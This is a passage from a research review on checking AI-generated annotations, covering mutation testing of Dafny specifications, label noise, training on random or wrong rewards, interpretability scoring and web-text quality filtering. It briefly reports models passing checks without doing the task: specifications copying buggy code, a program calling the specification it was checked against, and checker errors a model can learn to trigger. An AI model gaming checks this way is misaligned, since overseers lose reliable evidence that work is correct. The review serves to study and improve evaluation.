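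Some false acceptances were due to weak specifications, but in about 60% of them the model had described what the faulty code did as if it were the requirement. (The classification was automatic and agreed only moderately with human judgement.) The check can even favour such specifications. One correct program used a formula to count the cells in a rhombus. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, which passed at once. When it was also given the problem, it defined the count step by step, as the problem did. This specification was based more closely on the problem, but it failed because the prover couldn't connect the definition to the formula.

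### Mutation testing

Planted errors can reveal a weak specification even when the original program is correct. Mutation testing of a specification works as follows:

1. Start with a program that the verifier accepts.
2. Make one small change to the code, such as replacing `>` with `<` or deleting a line. The changed program is a mutant.
3. Run the verifier on the mutant with the specification and invariants unchanged.
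4. If the verifier rejects the mutant, the specification has caught, or "killed", it. If the verifier accepts it, the mutant has survived. A mutant that is no longer a legal program is invalid and doesn't count.
5. Divide the number of caught mutants by the number of valid ones to get the kill rate.
6. Examine the survivors. Each one either reveals a weakness in the specification or is equivalent to the original, meaning that the change makes no difference to what the program does.

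Here are five mutants of the `Max` program, tested first with its original postcondition and then with the second postcondition and a matching invariant added:

| Change to the code | Original specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | Caught | Caught |
| `i := 1` becomes `i := 2` | Caught | Caught |
| `m := a[i]` becomes `m := a[i] + 1` | Survives | Caught |
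| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | Survives | Survives |
| `m := a[0]` becomes `m := a[i]`, before i exists | Invalid | Invalid |
| Kill rate | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The fourth mutant is equivalent to the original, because replacing m with an equal number changes nothing. The stronger specification catches all of the other three mutants.

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, automated this process for Dafny. Their tool has 40 mutation operators, which are rules for making a particular kind of change. Thirty came from tools for other languages. The other ten came from studying 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects and reversing them to introduce bugs. The operators produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its valid mutants, excluding those on which the verifier timed out. Pooling the mutants from all programs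 gives 72%.

That left 30,459 survivors, too many to read. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 survivors in methods that had postconditions, which took one person eight hours. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original and could not decide about 50. The other 77 revealed five weak specifications, each in a different file, so about one in five of the sampled files had an accepted specification that missed something important. Three of the five had the empty-list problem. One of these programs was supposed to return the elements that two arrays share. Its specification required everything in the result to be in both arrays, but did not require the result to include every shared element.

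Language models had written four of the five programs. Other researchers had already found three of those four weaknesses using different methods, which is good evidence that the method finds real problems.

### Tests with known answers

Faria and colleagues used ordinary test cases to expose weak specifications. They removed every annotation from their 110 programs and had Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write new ones, using the verifier's error messages to revise them. Each program came with tests, such as one requiring a search for 3 in the array 1, 4, 4, 6 to return −1, meaning "not found". Dafny tries to prove the expected answer from the specification alone, without running the test or using the body of the method. If the specification allows a different answer, the proof fails.

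In one attempt at a simple search routine, Opus wrote two postconditions: if the result is −1, the value is absent, and if the result is 0 or more, the value is at that position. A result of −2 satisfies both conditions for any array. The routine passed verification, but the tests exposed the gap. The same thing happened in 7 of 165 failed attempts the researchers examined.

Together, the two models produced annotations that passed every check for 108 of the 110 programs. Faria and colleagues compared the specifications for all 110 with expert ones and found that 106 were logically equivalent. Three of the other four allowed inputs that the description ruled out, and one required more of the result than the description did. The researchers then added tests that a correct specification should fail, and Opus corrected all four specifications.

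Before that correction, about 4% of the specifications differed in meaning from the expert ones. That is a small share, but the programs were short and the researchers had prepared the tests carefully. The tests also depend on people knowing the right answers. Those answers are a small set of reference labels, so this method draws partly on the second view. It needs far fewer labels than labelling everything would, because a few well-chosen answers can rule out many wrong specifications.

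### Returning surviving mutants to the model

A model can also use the mutants its annotation missed to improve that annotation. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) applied this method to digital hardware. GPT-5.4 wrote assertions, which are conditions that a chip design must always satisfy. Software then planted 20 faults in the design per round. If the assertions caught fewer than 85% of the valid mutants, the model received the ones they missed and wrote stronger assertions.

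Six of seven designs reached kill rates between 90% and 100%. Four had their best result in the first round, so the loop could have improved the results of at most two of the six. The seventh, a memory controller, reached only 36.8% after four rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that many of its mutants changed timings in ways that had no visible effect within the 500 clock cycles the proof covered. If so, a low kill rate can come from mutants that no assertion could catch. They didn't measure how many accepted assertions failed to match the designers' intentions, so a high kill rate here shows only that the assertions are sensitive to changes in the design.

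Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, built a similar loop for C programs and then used the resulting specifications for a different task, proving properties of open-source code. They proved 1,022 of 1,421 properties, compared with 883 for OpenAI's Codex. SpecSyn also divides programs into smaller pieces, so stronger specifications may account for only part of the difference.

Once the model has seen the surviving mutants, a high kill rate on the same set is weaker evidence, because the model may have written assertions to fit them. Mutants that the model hasn't seen would be a fairer test. The problem is more serious when developers train a model to satisfy a checker.

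### One model specifies and another implements

None of these methods will catch a model that misreads the requirement and then writes a strong, precise specification of the wrong thing. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried to expose misreadings by having two models interpret the same eligibility rules from 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age and body mass index. One model turned the rules into a Dafny specification. The other wrote a program to decide who is eligible, and Dafny checked whether the two agreed for every possible patient.

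In a first version, both models received the same list of limits, already extracted from the text. The program passed in 50 of 52 cases, and the specifications caught every planted error. Both results look excellent, but the models had no chance to disagree about what the text meant. Maji then had each model read the text separately:

| Specifying model | Implementing model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
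| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% |

With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, agreement fell from 79% for texts with up to three conditions to 15% for texts with eight or more. Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts, since Maji told one model to read literally and the other to infer what the trial's designers meant.

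Across the four pairings, Dafny accepted 144 proofs, and further checks found fault with two. In one, no patient could satisfy the specification. In the other, the second model's program called the first model's specification instead of working out the rules itself, so the two were bound to agree. These two cases, 1.4% of the total, are only the failures that the checks could detect. Maji had no reference labels, so two models that misread a text in the same way would still count as agreeing. When two models disagreed, the experiment couldn't show which was right.

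### What planted errors can miss

People can plant only the errors they think of. The *MutDafny* results suggest this matters, because specifications caught 73% of the mutants from standard operators but only 67% of those modelled on real Dafny bug fixes. Equivalent mutants may explain some of the gap. Basing mutants on real mistakes is still the best defence, but it can't cover mistakes nobody has made yet.

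More than half of the surviving mutants that Amaral and colleagues examined were equivalent, so an uncorrected kill rate made the specifications look weaker than they were. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, and finding them by hand takes time. A kill rate is therefore more useful for finding gaps in specifications than for grading them.

The most serious limit is that a mutation test compares the specification with the program, not with what people wanted. Suppose someone asks for the largest number, the program returns the smallest, and a model writes an exact specification of "smallest". The program passes and every mutant that behaves differently fails, so the kill rate is 100% even though the specification is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, specifications that copied the faulty code caused more false acceptances than weak specifications did. Someone still has to read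 the specification or supply some correct answers. But a specification is usually much shorter than the program, and a surviving mutant gives the reader a concrete question, such as whether an empty list would be acceptable.

### Planted errors outside formal methods

Any check that is supposed to reject bad input can be mutation-tested. Hill did this with software that checks whether published results match the files behind them. He deleted, one at a time, the 112 statements that could reject a submission. For 75 of them every test still passed, so nothing in the test suite showed that those rejections worked. Fixing four known defects and adding tests for each did not improve coverage of the original 112. Writing a test for each rejection raised coverage to 112 of the 119 statements the software had by then. This is one person's study of his own software, but the method takes little effort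 and is easy to copy.

To test this kind of check, an engineer could take a correct set of TopoSizing's circuit labels, make 20 copies with one wrong role in each, and size the circuit with every copy. The share of copies that meet the specification within a fixed number of simulations estimates P(success | wrong), the probability that sizing succeeds with a wrong label. TopoSizing does not report this figure. If none of the 20 copies succeeds, the true rate is probably below 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 100 copies and no successes, the limit falls to 3%.

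The planted errors should resemble the model's own, such as GPT-4o's confusion of a feedback loop with the main signal path. Swapping the two transistors of a matched pair would test nothing, because they have the same function, so the changed version would be equivalent to the original.

Researchers could test human review in the same way, by mixing labels known to be wrong into a model's suggestions and counting how many the reviewers correct. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, this test would have helped show how much of the agreement with GPT-4 came from people accepting whatever label was suggested.

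One wrong label won't visibly affect a result that depends on millions of labels, such as the number of downloads from an app store. In such cases, the experimenter has to corrupt a known share of the labels, perhaps 10%, and measure how far the result falls. Replacing all the labels with random ones gives a null baseline.

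## Do wrong annotations lower the later score?

Planting an error tests whether a check catches that error. Other researchers have run whole training pipelines on annotations they knew to be partly or entirely wrong, and measured the later score. If wrong annotations reliably lower the score, a good score is evidence that the annotations are right. The score fell by 30 points in some of these experiments and hardly moved in others. In one much-discussed case, it rose almost as much with random annotations as with correct ones.

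### Random errors and systematic errors

Neural networks can learn from very bad labels if the mistakes are random. David Rolnick and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) that a network recognised handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy even after they added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. Random labels spread evenly over the ten digits, so among 101 labels for a picture of a 3, about 11 will be "3" and about 10 will be each of the other digits. A network that learns the most common label therefore still learns the right one, if it has enough examples to detect such a small difference.

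Labels can also matter little when the system gets its information elsewhere. In the 2022 paper *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models prompts containing a few labelled examples and found that replacing the labels with random ones barely lowered performance. The examples still showed the models the kind of text, the possible labels and the format of an answer.

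Systematic errors don't cancel out. Suppose a model labels film reviews and gets 90% right, but marks every sarcastic review as positive. A classifier trained on those labels will learn that sarcastic reviews are positive, and more reviews will only reinforce the mistake. Labels that are 70% accurate with random errors could therefore produce a better classifier than these. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the problem as a sum:

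classifier's error ≈ D(true labels, model's labels) + D(model's labels, classifier's predictions)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. More training data shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. Random errors add to the first term too, but they don't change the most likely label, so the classifier can still choose correctly.

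The same reasoning applies when the annotation is a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems, a checker marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the checker's mistakes are random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

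J, the measure of discrimination from the first section, sets the speed and direction of learning, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. When J is positive, the model still learns the right thing, but more slowly. When J is zero, it learns nothing, and when J is negative, it learns the wrong thing.

In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% for clean rewards. With half of the rewards reversed, the model didn't learn. The formula doesn't always predict the outcome, since another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, when J was still 0.4.

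Wrong answers that the model itself tends to give do more lasting damage. Average accuracy over five tests fell steadily as researchers put more of these answers in the answer key, by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of it and by 9.8 points at 100%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are a separate danger.

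A wrong label can also lead to a correct reward. Some methods have no answer key, so they treat the model's most common answer to a question as correct. At the start of one training run, only 37% of these labels were right, but 92% of the rewards based on them were. When the most common answer was wrong, most of the model's other attempts were wrong in different ways, so they didn't match the label and correctly got no reward. Success in such a run would show that the rewards were mostly right, even though most of the labels were wrong.

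### Classifiers trained on a model's labels

Lu and Smith measured the effect of real language-model labels. They used two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to label texts from four collections. They then trained a smaller classifier, RoBERTa, on each set of labels and on the reference labels, and tested it against reference labels. Each figure is an average of five training runs.

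| Classifier's accuracy | Reference labels | Labels from 3B model | Labels from 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political stance in manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

Bad labels can lower the later score. They lowered it by 30 points on product categories, but by less than one point on film reviews. An accuracy of 93% on film reviews would be no reason to prefer the reference labels over either model's labels.

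Some of the damage also didn't show up in accuracy. On the manifestos, 82% of the classifier's predictions stayed the same across the five runs with reference labels, but only 50% did with the 3B model's labels and 30% with the 7B model's. The larger model's labels gave higher accuracy but less stable predictions. Anyone relying on the classification of a particular text would need to know how stable it is, which a single run wouldn't show.

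Correcting some of the labels and training again can show whether wrong labels were the cause. Lu and Smith had the 7B model label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and substituted a human label wherever its answers changed. Accuracy on the manifestos rose from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% reached with reference labels throughout. When they instead substituted human labels where the model's probabilities showed the most uncertainty, accuracy was 71.1%. Correcting labels therefore improves the score only if it fixes mistakes that affect the classifier.

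These drops were visible because the test used trusted labels. Lu and Smith found that the labelling model and the classifiers trained on its labels both did poorly on rare categories. If they had tested the classifiers against labels from the same model, the shared mistakes would have counted as correct answers.

### Segmentation models trained on Taurus labels

In *Taurus*, Hu and Sharma (2026) report a similar result for medical scans with a much newer language model. They describe a system that labels the aorta, the body's largest artery, in CT scans. An automated program outlines the aorta, and Anthropic's Claude reviews and edits the outline. Hu and Sharma trained segmentation models, which learn to draw such outlines, on labels from several sources. They scored each model by the Dice overlap between its outlines and human outlines in other scans, where 1 means the two outlines coincide.

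| Labels used for training | Outer edge of aneurysms | Blood channel and calcium |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.975 | 0.804 |
| Automated program alone | 0.583 | 0.507 |
| Automated program, then Claude's review and edits | 0.699 | 0.522 |
| Automated program, without the scans Claude flagged | 0.555 | 0.679 |

Before the experiment, Hu and Sharma expected models trained on the reviewed labels to come within 0.03 of those trained on human labels. The models trained on reviewed labels fell short by 0.28 on both sets of scans.

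The errors were not random. In 13 of the 78 training scans in the second set, the program had misread which way up the scan was, so it put the starting outline on the spine. Claude's editing tools could not repair this, and its review made no real difference to the trained models. Leaving out the scans Claude flagged raised the average score, but the gain came from a few test scans, and the score for the typical scan hardly changed. On the aneurysm scans, the same filter removed 74 of 130 training examples, and the score fell. A change in the later score can therefore reflect the number of labels as well as their quality.

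These labels came from the first version of Taurus. The latest version's labels match human ones much better, with a median score of 0.81 on 38 test scans, up from 0.41. Nobody has yet trained segmentation models on the newer labels. Hu and Sharma also caution that some of the human outlines are probably wrong, and a label that is more accurate than the human outline gets a lower score for differing from it.

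### Random rewards and MATH-500

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that a score can rise without correct annotations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model, by reinforcement learning, varying only the rule for rewarding its answers. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
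|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Answers matching a known wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Answers chosen by a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss are the null baseline, and they account for 21.4 of the 29.1 points. A gain of 20 points therefore doesn't show that the rewards were accurate. In terms of Bayes' rule, P(success | right) / P(success | wrong) is about 1 for such a gain.

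Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to help models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, and made some of them worse. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, so a large gain in one of them would have been good evidence that the rewards were correct. The gains from random and wrong rewards also shrank on a newer test. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and correct ones added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

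Researchers have since disagreed about why random rewards helped. The main proposed explanations are memorised test questions, a side effect of the training algorithm, and an ability the model already had but seldom used.

### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems. It had evidently seen much of MATH-500 before, and training with random rewards might simply have made it recall the answers more often.

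They then generated arithmetic problems with random numbers, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's accuracy on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve accuracy, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged performance. This fits the memory explanation, but long sums are also a different kind of problem from competition questions, so novelty may not be the only reason for the result.

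Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that as training with wrong rewards continued, the model assigned higher probability to the answers of MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the text as a whole. They traced the recall of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's score on tests it had memorised by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

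However, Yan and colleagues also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, with improvements on mostly the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this gain to better formatting and existing ability, so even on their account memory isn't the whole explanation.

### The training algorithm

The original experiments used the GRPO algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the words in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. With coin-toss rewards, these changes should cancel out over many problems.

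Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a word's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a word with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common choices can therefore gain more probability than rare ones, so random rewards may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in 2025 but presented clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

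Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, the score often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculate that the training signal without clipping is at least 17 times as large as the correction clipping makes to it, and infer that clipping is too weak to matter. That calculation is less convincing than the runs because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the large signal points in random directions and mostly cancels out, while a small systematic correction can accumulate. It is harder to explain why the two sets of runs conflict, but differences in prompts and settings may be the cause.

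Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If n of a group's G answers are correct, they calculate the average loss of useful signal as

average loss = n(G − n) / G

For a group of 16, this is 4 when half of the answers are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are, but it is also about 0.9 when only one is. The average loss also equals the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given to correct answers. The formula can help explain why training a strong model with random rewards is relatively stable, but it doesn't explain why the model would improve.

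They also found the effect outside Qwen. A Llama model previously trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before the run became unstable and collapsed. Memorized answers may still explain the gain, since Chen and colleagues say the models it derives from had also seen MATH-500.

### Ability the model already had

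Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even when it cannot run it. Shao and colleagues found code in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. They got much of the benefit without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, which helps explain why the effect depended on the model.

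*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, reports that a prompt unrelated to the problems gave Qwen a gain of 19.4% on MATH-500 over its default prompt. If the default prompt makes a model look worse than it is, almost any training may appear to improve it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version with a few worked examples in the prompt, since adding them requires no training.

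*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that memory can't explain every gain. The study used newly generated arithmetic word problems and two saved versions of one model, OLMo-2. The earlier version came from the end of the main training stage, and the later one had further training on more task-focused data. Both then learned from the same sets of answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

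| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the model being trained. The later version had probably acquired skills that it didn't yet use reliably, and training made it use them more. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random words. One version's accuracy still reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the whole prompt was random.

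The best runs exaggerate the effect. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses information about the correct answers, which the experiment was designed to exclude. The averages avoid this problem and are still higher for the later version.

### Where the dispute stands

Gupta and Joshi's survey of work up to September 2026 lists the mechanism as an open question. The explanations are compatible, though, and account for different parts of the evidence. Memory probably explains much of the Qwen gain on MATH-500, because the model could complete many of the problems from a fragment, but it can't explain gains on newly generated problems. Existing ability fits the widest range of results, including the improvement from changing only the prompt, but it doesn't explain how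 random rewards bring that ability out. Clipping could do this, but the experiments on it conflict.

None of these explanations requires the rewards to be accurate. Shao and colleagues now say that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any real improvement in capability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends routinely running random or wrong rewards as a control and testing methods on several families of models. A test that the model has already seen is a poor way to judge annotations, because the score can rise for reasons unrelated to them.

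### Descriptions of features inside neural networks

Language models also annotate other neural networks. As a network processes text, each layer represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts this list into a longer one, where nearly every entry is zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original from it. The entries in the longer list are called features. If a feature is nonzero mainly on words about sailing, it may represent sailing.

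A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe. Researchers therefore show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask for a description. "Fuzzing" is a way to score the result:

1. Software takes texts and marks certain words. In some texts the feature is active on the marked words, and in others it isn't.
2. A language model reads the description and judges which texts have correct marks.
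3. The score measures how well it separates the two kinds of text, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

Here the description is the annotation, and the later task is predicting the feature's activity. Researchers often take high scores as a sign that they have found concepts the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this with a null baseline in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, which left networks that had learned nothing about language. They trained sparse autoencoders on the random and the normal networks, had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and compared the fuzzing scores.

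In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, and for the largest Pythia model their curves overlapped. Scores separated the two better for the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work on single-layer networks. In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the network's representation of each word with new random noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell close to what guessing would give.

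The control shows that fuzzing can detect bad descriptions. When a feature's activity follows no consistent pattern in the text, no description can predict when it is active. A random network, however, processes the same word in the same way each time, so a feature in it can respond reliably to the word "bank". The description "active on the word bank" is then accurate. Many of the high scores from random networks may therefore be deserved.

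A high score can support the claim that a description correctly predicts when a feature is active, but not that the network learned the concept described. Heap and colleagues found some evidence that features in trained and random networks differ, although the fuzzing score doesn't reflect this difference. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few words.

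A test of the further claim would have to examine what the network does. If a feature represents sailing, increasing its activity should make the network write more about sailing. A random network doesn't write coherently, so its features could not pass this test, however accurate their descriptions. Yan and colleagues applied the same logic to neurons. They predicted that certain neurons trigger memorised answers, then changed the score by adjusting those neurons.

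### Choosing a null baseline

The right null baseline depends on the claim. Researchers can test whether a description fits a feature by shuffling the descriptions among features and scoring them again. To test whether the network learned the feature, they need to compare it with a random network that has its own accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues' results would have looked reassuring with the noise control alone, because the trained network beat it easily.

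Leaving out annotations, as plain TuRBO does, also removes the side effects of labelling, such as a smaller search space. Shuffling the labels keeps those side effects and removes only the correct match between label and object. In TopoSizing, this would mean giving each transistor the role of another transistor in the same circuit.

Deliberately wrong labels need checking too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that built a set of wrong answers to mathematics problems, but 16.4% of the answers were correct. They had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the checking software missed an equivalent form. Mistakes like this make a pipeline seem more tolerant of errors than it is.

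A null baseline also needs several runs. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, one run with random rewards reached 80% while most others barely improved. Suppose a team runs its pipeline once with the real annotations and 19 times with shuffled ones. If the real annotations are no better than shuffled ones, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the run with real annotations has a 5% chance of coming first. With four shuffled runs, that chance is 20%.

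Beating the baseline shows that the annotations contain some useful information, but many of them may still be wrong. The classifier that Lu and Smith trained on the smaller model's product labels would almost certainly have beaten one trained on shuffled labels, yet it put about a third of products in the wrong category.

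## Does success in one use carry over to another?

A label that has helped with one task often stays attached to its document, and other people who use it for different tasks tend to trust it because of that earlier success. The largest example is the filtering of web text. Language models learn from trillions of words of web text, but much of the web is advertising, spam and lists, so developers score pages for quality and train on the highest-scoring ones. A page's score is an annotation, and training a model is the downstream task.

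### How FineWeb-Edu was made

The best-known scores come from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started from FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, and filtered it in four steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, read 460,000 randomly chosen pages and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value. It added a point for each condition a page met. The third point, for example, required coherent text that introduces key ideas from school curricula. The prompt focused on school-level knowledge so that the model wouldn't favour highly technical pages.
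2. Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict these scores, since running Llama on every page would have taken far too much computing.
3. The classifier scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of processor time.
4. They kept the pages with a rounded score of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the total.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.82 on 50,000 pages held back from training. The reference labels were Llama's scores, so the F1 score measures how well the classifier copies Llama. It could be just as high if both models misjudged the pages' educational value.

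Penedo and colleagues justified the filter by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. With FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They also chose a minimum score of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests such as HellaSwag, which involves choosing the likely continuation of an everyday situation. A version with a minimum of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), so whether another 4 trillion tokens count as educational depends on a compromise between test scores.

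Similar filters are now common. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, list DCLM and Nemotron-CC among the corpora that use them, and Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models. Other teams have adapted FineWeb-Edu's method to Chinese, German, mathematics and code.

### Filters that don't imitate their examples

A common explanation of why filtering works is that it finds web pages resembling a small, trusted collection of good text. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) tested this explanation on a method that trains a classifier to tell the trusted documents from ordinary web pages. The filter then keeps the pages the classifier rates as most likely to belong to the collection.

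They trained models with 350 million parameters on pages from increasingly strict filters, then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and how well it predicted the text of the trusted collection. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy. But for every collection except ARC-Easy itself, predictions improved at first and then got worse. For two collections, models from the strictest filters predicted the text less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text. If stricter filtering had improved accuracy by imitating the collection, the models should also have become better at predicting it.

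The cause is the quantity that the classifier learns. An ideal classifier ranks documents by the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p_trusted(x) / p_web(x)

where the two terms are the probability of document x in the trusted collection and on the web. Suppose that a million documents from each source include these numbers of documents like A and like B:

| | Trusted collection | Web | Likelihood ratio | Classifier's score, r / (1 + r) |
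|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents like A | 400 | 200 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Documents like B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |

A is four times as typical of the trusted collection as B, but B gets the higher score because it is much rarer on the web. A filter that requires a ratio of at least 5 keeps B and drops A. The filtered pages then contain no text like A, so a model trained on them gets worse at predicting a kind of text that is common in the collection.

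Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one trusted collection into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also the most similar to the benchmark questions, which helps explain why accuracy rose anyway.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues built a trusted collection large enough to train on, then used it as the example for filtering web pages. A model trained on the collection scored 50.1%, and a model trained on the selected pages scored 53.8%. They conclude that this kind of filtering should be seen only as a way to align training data with the evaluations.

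These results apply to FineWeb-Edu only indirectly. They come from studying the filtering method mostly with trusted collections that no language model had scored, such as answers from Reddit and sets of instructions with responses. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts a score instead of separating two collections, so the likelihood ratio doesn't describe it exactly. But people had wrongly taken better benchmark results as a sign that the filter selected text like the trusted collection. Inferring from benchmark results that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects educational text is no safer.

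### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA. They had a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from NVIDIA's classifiers both rose by just over 0.4. In a second experiment with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, they sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average score rose in all 26.

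Rewriting reversed the filter's decision for some pages. The paper's abstract gives the share as about 7% with FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of NVIDIA's classifiers. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of the text.

These reversals are less clearly mistakes. The scoring prompt rewards coherent, well-organised writing, so a tidier version of a page may deserve a higher score. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for phones, uses rephrasing to improve pages that come close to high educational quality. An accepted page is a false acceptance only if the rewritten version is still not educational or not useful for training. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train a model on the newly accepted pages, so their usefulness for training is untested.

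Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama 3.1 70B, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz infer that much of the problem begins with the language model's scores, before the classifier learns from them.

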